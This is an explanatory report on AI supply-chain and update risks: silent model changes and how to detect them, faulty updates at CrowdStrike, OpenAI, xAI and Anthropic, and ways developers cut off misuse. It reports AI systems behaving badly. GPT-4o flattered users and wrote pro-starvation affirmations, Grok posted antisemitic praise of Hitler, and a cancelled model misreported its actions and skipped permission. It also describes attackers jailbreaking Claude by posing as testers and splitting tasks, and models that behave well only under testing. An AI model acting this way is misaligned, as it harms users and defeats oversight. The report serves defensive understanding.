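*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test for whether the model behind an API has changed. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these values. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and on different chips, so the test compares ten earlier replies with ten later ones.

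For each token *i*, the researchers average its log probability over the earlier replies (*a*ᵢ) and over the later ones (*b*ᵢ). The test statistic is the average gap over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

They then repeatedly split the 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and compute *S* for each split. If the model has not changed, the real split should look like any random one. The p-value is the share of random splits whose *S* is at least as large as the real split's, so a small p-value is evidence of a change.

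To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models by retraining them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The test had an AUC of 0.915, which means that *S* is larger for a comparison with a changed model than for one with an unchanged model about 91.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A method based on algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compares longer answers scored 0.670. A year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with the new test, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two. At one request an hour, though, a customer would need ten hours to collect the ten later replies.

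The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the customer picks, so AUC does not measure it. At the conventional threshold of 5%, a customer that tested once a day would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold, which will miss more small changes.

The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. At the hosting company Fireworks, they flagged nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of about two per endpoint per year. They could not confirm these changes from outside the company. New chips or serving software can trigger the test, as can new weights. The researchers deliberately count hardware and software changes too, because they can affect a customer's application.

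The biggest limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes a method that needs only the returned text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

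These ties matter because of temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always returns its top token. On an ordinary prompt, a small change to the weights doesn't change the top token, so the customer sees no difference. On a tied prompt, the model returns sometimes one answer and sometimes another, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and leave only one. The researchers proved that, for almost any small change, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to a test shrinks to nothing on an ordinary prompt and grows without limit on a tied one.

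Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial APIs. The method, which they tried on 131 live endpoints, was about as accurate as those that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods. It could also help honest providers notice their own mistakes. The paper notes that the errors that misrouted Claude requests in 2025 went undetected for weeks.

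A provider might replace the model for only some requests, which makes the substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a test for this case whose false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, the auditor has to score every answer with the model the provider claims to run, which is possible for downloadable weights but not for a proprietary model that only its developer holds.

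*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the developer's official one. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. Because the method uses the official API as its reference, it can't show whether that API is still serving the model the customer approved.

Tests like these are better at catching careless providers than deceptive ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A lone "x" arriving every hour would be easy to spot. The tests can also miss changes made by an honest provider, because a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests would probably not change the reply to "x".

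Such a test could partly substitute for the missing hash. The bank would record a set of replies when it accepts a version of Relay, store them with the SBOM, and repeat the test on a schedule. If the replies changed, the bank would rerun its own support questions to find out whether the change matters. It has to collect the first set in advance because the old model may no longer be available after an unannounced replacement.

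## Updates that failed without an attacker: CrowdStrike, GPT-4o and Grok

An update channel can spread harm even when nobody has broken into it. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated the SolarWinds attack, sent out a file it had written and checked itself, and the file crashed millions of its customers' computers. In 2025 OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sent out changes that made their AI products behave badly, but the products kept running, so the problem showed only in their answers.

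### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of an attack. The company calls the installed program a sensor. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. That part also loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by two routes. One is for new versions of the sensor, which contain code. CrowdStrike tests these on its own machines and with early adopters before offering them to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other route is for small files of patterns that the sensor uses to detect suspicious activity. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike sends these files straight from its servers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review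 (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, describes such a file as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". CrowdStrike released these files without the staged rollout it used for code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. That version could handle a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange messages. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern of this type that CrowdStrike sent had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The sensor therefore never had to look up the missing value. On July 19 a new pattern required a specific match in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value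 from a list of 20, ran past the end into other memory, and crashed Windows.

Several of CrowdStrike's checks might have caught this, but they all missed it. Its build tools did not compare the two numbers. Its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the new pattern against the definition, which specified 21 fields, and passed it. The company had stress-tested the new type in March using a different pattern, and it did not run July's pattern through the real sensor before release. Four earlier patterns had worked after release, which added to its confidence. Microsoft's certification programme could not have caught the problem either, because it tests each sensor release with the pattern files that exist at the time.

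The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. GeekWire reported that Microsoft estimated it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services, including airline systems.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed, because the sensor had saved the file to disk. When one of those computers restarted, the driver loaded early, read the file and could crash Windows again before a corrected version arrived. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which leaves out most drivers, and delete the file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless they could automate it. By July 29, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike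 counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update. The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it. The company now tests every new pattern, releases patterns in stages, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

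### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, went through a fuller review than CrowdStrike's file. The updated model still flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened. The programmer Simon Willison had found the company's earlier account thin, but on his blog he compared this one to a good outage post-mortem (Willison, 2025).

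The update changed the model's reinforcement learning, a stage after initial training in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had developed several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback.

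Before launch, OpenAI tested the new model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The users who got it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users.

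OpenAI therefore had to choose between good A/B test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the model because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weak evidence against the testers' concerns, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged the training by that same approval. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well on such a test.

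The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24, to the next day. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a serious example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

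OpenAI monitored users' feedback and its own data for two days and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. It edited the model's system instructions late that night to reduce the flattery quickly, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The old model was fully back about five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI has not said how many used the faulty version.

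### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, which xAI owns. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system instructions to make it ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

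A more conspicuous change followed on May 14, when someone at xAI altered Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Users who asked about baseball or video games got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented its review process. xAI did not name the person or say when it removed the text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI took nearly two days to explain the incident, according to Newsday (2025).

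xAI promised to publish Grok's system instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The review rule already existed, so the weakness was that an employee was technically able to bypass it.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated the code that prepares requests for Grok on X. The new code mistakenly added old instructions that the company had stopped using, and Grok began posting antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off that afternoon, 16 hours after the update went live. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and retested it before bringing the bot back.

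To find the cause, xAI used ablation, removing parts of the instructions and watching how the answers changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines xAI blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Two others, much blander, told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to match extremist posts when it should have challenged them or declined to answer. A reviewer could easily have approved the blander lines, and a reviewer of the July update may never have seen them, because the update changed code without proposing new instructions.

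This account is probably incomplete. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed its published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that line on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The deliberate change may have contributed to the behaviour along with the accidental one, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. They could at least see the deliberate change, because xAI published the instructions.

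### Release checks in 2026

A more recent case suggests that testing is still a weak defence against small behavioural faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that worsened Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, which uses Claude to read and write code.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. It wanted to shorten delays that made the program look frozen, and its own tests showed only slightly worse results. After users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting easier to find. But most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

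On March 26, Anthropic changed the tool to save time when users returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The tool was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every later step too, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

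The last change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep messages short, with a limit of 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

These checks were more thorough than CrowdStrike's in 2024, but users still found the problems first. Anthropic has promised to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's system instructions and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. It will also have more employees use the public version, which should help especially with problems like the idle-session bug, because staff had been using different builds from customers. Newer models may also help catch such bugs. When Anthropic later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to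 review the faulty code with the related code available, it found the bug, but the previous model, Opus 4.6, did not.

OpenAI offers better evidence of progress on large releases. In 2025 it tracked deception mostly to measure general progress, and a bad result did not block a launch. After the GPT-4o rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had become worse at telling users what it had done, which it did not always do honestly, and at asking their permission, which it sometimes skipped (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). OpenAI failed to make this kind of decision in April 2025. However, one cancelled flagship model is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles minor updates, and the public seldom hears about a small change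 that a company stopped in time.

### How quickly developers noticed and reversed the changes

The table measures each reversal from the start of the release.

| Update | First sign of trouble | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike pattern file | Windows computers crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; about ten days to near-complete recovery |
| GPT-4o | Flattering answers | About three days to the first fix; about five to full rollback |
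| Grok, May 2025 | Political replies to unrelated questions | Probably a few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | 16 hours, by switching the bot off |
| Claude Code effort setting | Answers seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
| Claude Code idle-session bug | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limit | A 3% drop on one test | 4 days |

The updates spread quickly in every case with a known rollout time. CrowdStrike's file reached millions of machines in little more than an hour, and OpenAI took about a day to move ChatGPT to the new model. Detection times varied much more. CrowdStrike's crashes were unmistakable, and Grok's replies were public, so thousands of people could see the same fault. A programmer using Claude Code sees only their own sessions, where quality varies even without a faulty update. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March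 but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Severity also affects how quickly a company reverses an update, since any company will switch off a bot that praises Hitler sooner than it will restore a slower default setting. Anthropic also chose the lower effort setting deliberately and defended it for a month, so those 34 days partly reflect a disagreement with its users.

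Reversal was easier for the AI companies because they ran the models on their own servers. CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster than OpenAI restored its model, but the crash had already disabled the machines that needed the correction. An update that breaks its own channel is especially hard to repair, and a customer-run model could fail in the same way if a bad release stopped the software that installs new ones. Restoring a hosted model changes its later answers, but it doesn't undo the effects of flawed code that a customer has already used or advice that someone has already followed.

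Releasing the update to a small group first would probably have contained the CrowdStrike crash, because the first few machines would have failed immediately. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small group, but the group liked the model, so the test did not prevent the failure.

### What a pinned version would have prevented

Pinning the model's weights would have protected customers from only one of the six AI changes in the table, the GPT-4o update. OpenAI changed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a business using a pinned version through the API could keep the model it had tested, but ordinary ChatGPT users could not pin a version. In the other five cases, xAI and Anthropic left the weights the same and changed the instructions, settings or code around the model. A programmer who had selected Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code still got worse results.

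CrowdStrike's customers had the same problem with ordinary software. Many had reason to think they controlled their updates, because they could keep an older version of the sensor. But the faulty file arrived by a separate route and crashed any Windows sensor from version 7.11 onwards that received it. Keeping an older version helped only if it predated 7.11, which was released on February 28, almost five months earlier.

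A more useful pin would therefore cover everything that can change the product's behaviour, including instructions, filters, settings and client software. Saved instructions can bring back some of the old behaviour, but they reproduce it fully only if the underlying model is also the old one. The Decoder reported that The New York Times tested how Grok's politics had shifted by running xAI's past instructions through the API and asking 41 political questions.

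Pinning everything also blocks fixes. A customer who had frozen Claude Code on April 1 would have kept the idle-session bug after Anthropic fixed it. A CrowdStrike customer who holds back pattern files for a week goes without the new detections for that time. Freezing a hosted model's safety filters would likewise delay the fix if someone found a new way around them. For weights, delay is usually safer, because customers can test a new model on their own work while the old one keeps running.

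That option lasts only until the developer retires the old version. Suppose the bank with the Relay assistant has pinned the March version of the hosted model, and the developer gives 60 days' notice of retirement, the minimum that Anthropic promises for its public models. The bank spends 30 days testing the replacement and finds that it invents refund rules. It then has 30 days to rewrite its instructions, add a filter, persuade the developer to fix the model, or find another supplier. If it does nothing, the assistant stops working on the retirement date. If it switches to the replacement and discovers a worse fault a week later, it can't go back.

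Forced retirement therefore turns an unannounced change into a scheduled one, which helps customers if they use the time to test. A customer that ignores new versions until the deadline may have to deal with changes from several releases at once, making it harder to tell which release caused a problem. Developers have fair reasons for retiring models, since each old version takes up hardware and keeps its known flaws in service. CrowdStrike's sensor policy has a similar effect without a fixed date, because a customer who stays two versions behind still has to move forward whenever the company releases a new one.

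The bank would be in a stronger position if it ran Relay on its own servers. After retirement, the developer would usually stop providing fixes and support, but the installed copy would keep working unless the licence required the bank to stop using it. The bank could move some of its customers to the new version first, and move them back if the refund problem appeared. But it would also be responsible for every flaw in a model that nobody was repairing.

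## Cutting off misuse: hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer that runs its own model can respond to misuse by closing customers' accounts, limiting how fast they can use the model or removing the feature they are abusing. In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue that developers of the most capable models should keep these powers and prepare to use them quickly. They borrowed much of the paper from the way security teams respond to break-ins.

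### Why tests before release are not enough

Testers cannot try every use of a general-purpose model, and some problems arise only when real attackers target the model or it is connected to other companies' software. A deceptive model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A model can become more dangerous after release with no change to its weights, because users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or build it into agents (programs that let a model carry out long tasks by itself).

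O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A company raises the limit on how many requests customers can send each hour, which makes agents practical to run on its model for the first time. Most customers build useful products, but one group uses agents to destabilise a small country's government. Without having to withdraw the model, the company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and similar customers, then looks for the culprits.

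The paper sorts the possible responses into five kinds. It discusses most of the preparation for all five together, so the table's last column pairs each response with the preparation it depends on most.

| Response | Examples | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account; admit only approved customers | Ways to identify users, including those who come through another company's app |
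| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour | Records of normal use; a list of essential customers to exempt |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous answers; stop customers from retraining the model | Working filters, and tests of whether a fix causes new faults |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications; block web browsing | A usage policy and checks on who customers are |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut power to its servers; delete it | Backup systems for customers; someone with authority to act at any hour |

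A developer should also decide in advance what evidence will trigger each response, and include its right to respond in customers' contracts. Another of the paper's scenarios shows why authority to act matters. A model starts giving strange answers at one in the morning, and the developer's system automatically suspends most customers once complaints pass 3% of responses. The remaining customers still get strange answers. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down under a plan the company has already agreed on.

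Shutting down a model can break every product built on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They also expect companies to become more hesitant to shut a model down as customers grow more dependent on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but few customers had built anything on either. A company that shuts down its model may also lose business to a rival that leaves an equally dangerous one running.

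The paper considers these drawbacks carefully, but it mostly assumes the developer acts in good faith. It also applies only where the developer, or another company above the user in the supply chain, controls access. It calls the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for published weights and advises developers to look for other ways to give researchers access.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

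A real case tested the argument two years later. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

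Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got round the training by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Their sustained activity gave them away. At its peak, they were sending several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

This supports O'Brien and colleagues on an important point. Monitoring across many requests succeeded where the safeguard inside the model failed. Such monitoring requires access to all the requests, which the developer of a hosted model usually has. When an attacker runs a copy on their own computer, nobody else can see the requests.

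Anthropic investigated for ten days. It contained the problem by banning accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks to try to prevent a recurrence, and began building systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

But the attackers had already stolen passwords and data, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, just as disabling Sunburst did not remove the SolarWinds attackers.

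The harm the bans prevented is hard to estimate. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, and it could not see what the group did after losing Claude. Ten days is also long compared with the attack. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude needed two to six hours to get into a database, copy its contents and sort them by value.

### Attackers with stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a newer problem, the theft of API keys. An API key is a secret code that a paying customer's programs use to identify themselves to a hosted model. Attackers who steal one use the model for free, and their activity appears in the developer's records as the customer's.

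In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, news organisations and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests mixed with those of real customers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform alone, some of them containing people's political opinions. In a separate case, criminals thought to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks.

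Blocking a user works only if the developer knows who the user is. If the developer cancels a stolen key, it also cuts off the customer the key was stolen from, and a thief with more keys can switch to another. The developer can also have little time to react. Anthropic reports that one ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If the developer acts only after a ten-day investigation, it can protect later victims but not that one.

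Bans may do more good against harms that build slowly. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to run about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real readers had responded to them. Influence campaigns need an audience, so stopping one early could prevent most of the damage. This one might have failed anyway, since most of the influence material Anthropic found attracted little attention. Another operation, in the Central African Republic, was already broadcasting daily on local radio by the time Anthropic, alerted by outside investigators, removed the account behind it.

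### Google's removal of Gemma

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and also hosts them, so it can withdraw one form of access without affecting the other. On October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter complaining that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reported that within hours Google announced it was taking Gemma off AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models.

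TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reproduces Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use the company had never intended. Google kept Gemma on its API, according to VentureBeat.

Google had removed the easiest way to reach Gemma, but anyone who had downloaded the model could keep running it, and it could still generate false accusations. The removal most affected the people least able to run the model themselves. It was a sensible step if the aim was to stop casual users from treating Gemma as a reference work, but it would have been nearly useless against someone who wanted to produce defamatory stories.

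Users later reported in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the API no longer recognised Gemma 3, although Gemma 4 still worked. Developers who had relied on the hosted version could still download the weights and run Gemma 3 elsewhere.

Google cannot disable a downloaded copy of Gemma or change it without the user's knowledge, and neither can a government that pressures Google or a criminal who breaks into its servers. For the same reason, Google cannot stop a dangerous user or repair the copy as OpenAI repaired GPT-4o. If the espionage group had used downloaded weights on its own machines, no developer would have noticed the flood of requests, and the defence would have depended entirely on the targets.

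Cloud companies can keep some control over a model after its developer has lost it. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large AI deployments run in data centres owned by these companies, which know how much computing each customer uses and can cut it off. They suggest identity checks on large customers and a direct line to law enforcement. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that governments can still act at the right chokepoints after a developer has lost control. These measures would reach a large service more easily than a small group with its own hardware. Monitoring customers closely enough to recognise misuse would also remove some of the privacy that attracts people to running their own model.

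### Chinese models that nobody can switch off

A model can be a supply-chain risk even if its developer cannot reach it. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The report's case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool.

Airbnb's arrangement shows how little control the original developer may have. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' finding that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers belonging to US-based providers. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer and has no commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba has no account to close and no way to send an update.

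The chairmen nevertheless compare these models to Chinese telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. In their foreword to the report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, the chairmen argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

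Their concerns about the weights themselves are reasonable. A developer could train a hidden behaviour into a model before publishing it, and according to the report, ordinary evaluations may miss it. Keeping Alibaba away from the running copy does not help if the fault was already there when the customer downloaded the model. But this gap in testing applies to models from every country, and a customer can at least test a downloaded copy for as long as it likes without the copy changing.

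Dependence on future versions is a separate problem. The chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* also reported that China was weighing export restrictions. This threat is slower than a sudden shutdown. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions of Qwen, Airbnb would still have its current copy and time to change supplier.

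The Huawei comparison therefore works well for the cost of removal but poorly for sabotage after delivery. The chairmen's proposals partly reflect this. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill of materials would help agencies find the models, but only if every company in the chain declared the original, because an adapted copy's hash would not reveal its origin.

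### Bans that miss, and bans that hit the wrong customer

A banned user can move to another model. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese attack tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also cites an American developer's finding that the newest downloadable model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

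Anthropic mainly responds by sharing what it learns with other companies and the authorities, so that a banned group has fewer places to go. It also found no misuse of its most capable models in the 2026 cases, except by one customer who was copying a model's abilities. Criminals' behaviour offers some support for bans. One Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping among other things to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. The attacker probably would not have gone to that trouble if they thought free models were just as good, although stolen keys also gave them free computing and a false identity.

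On this evidence, a ban mostly delays an attacker, and the delay gets shorter as downloadable models improve. O'Brien and colleagues concede this. A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the stronger model would have found.

Mistaken suspensions are harder to assess. A security firm testing a client's network sends much the same requests as an attacker, which is why the espionage group posed as a security firm. When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can also flag more innocent customers than attackers. Suppose 100 of a developer's million customers are attackers, and its detector flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so if the developer banned everyone flagged, roughly eleven bans in twelve would be wrong.

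Human investigation reduces the errors but takes longer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. These were probably among the clearest, so they do not show how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake.

Graded responses are the best reply to this objection. A developer that suspects an account can slow it down or block one feature while reviewing the evidence, and a hospital or power company can have an agreed backup. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers consider refunds. None of this fully protects a small business whose only product stops working for a week.

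### Cutting off customers because of who owns them

A developer can also revoke access when a customer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025) bars organisations controlled by owners in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm loses access even if it has followed every usage rule. The Decoder reported that Chinese technology groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

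Anthropic gave security reasons for its ownership rule, saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could use Claude to build tools that end up with the military. The rule also keeps customers in China from getting around a ban by signing up through an office abroad.

Anthropic also gave a commercial reason in the same announcement, writing that such companies could use its models to advance their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. One method it had in mind was distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The restriction also fit the politics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services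 for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted.

The company could reply that the policy was expensive. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions and called the policy the first public move by a major American AI firm to block customers by ownership. Such a loss makes short-term profit an unlikely motive, but a company might accept it to protect its lead over rivals.

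Later evidence strengthens the concern about distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation harms Anthropic's business and may also help a foreign military, so commercial and security motives support the same policy, and outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI in July 2025 is easier to classify because it relied on a clause about competing products.

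For customers, the developer's motive matters less than whether they can predict a cut-off. If the developer publishes an ownership test, a company can check its own shareholders against it. But a company that fails the test can be cut off even if it has behaved well, and the developer can write a new test next year. Pentagon officials later worried that Anthropic might cut them off too.

Refusing customers can also strengthen the alternatives. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) observed that the absence of OpenAI's products in China had spurred the growth of Chinese models, though American export controls and China's industrial policy probably contributed too. A company that has lost a hosted model through no fault of its own has a strong reason to choose downloadable weights next time. If it does, no developer can cut it off for misuse either.

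## The US ban on Kaspersky updates

A government can also close an update channel because it distrusts the supplier. In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce did this to Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company. The ban covered new sales from July and, ten weeks later, updates for copies that Americans already had.

### The Department's reasons

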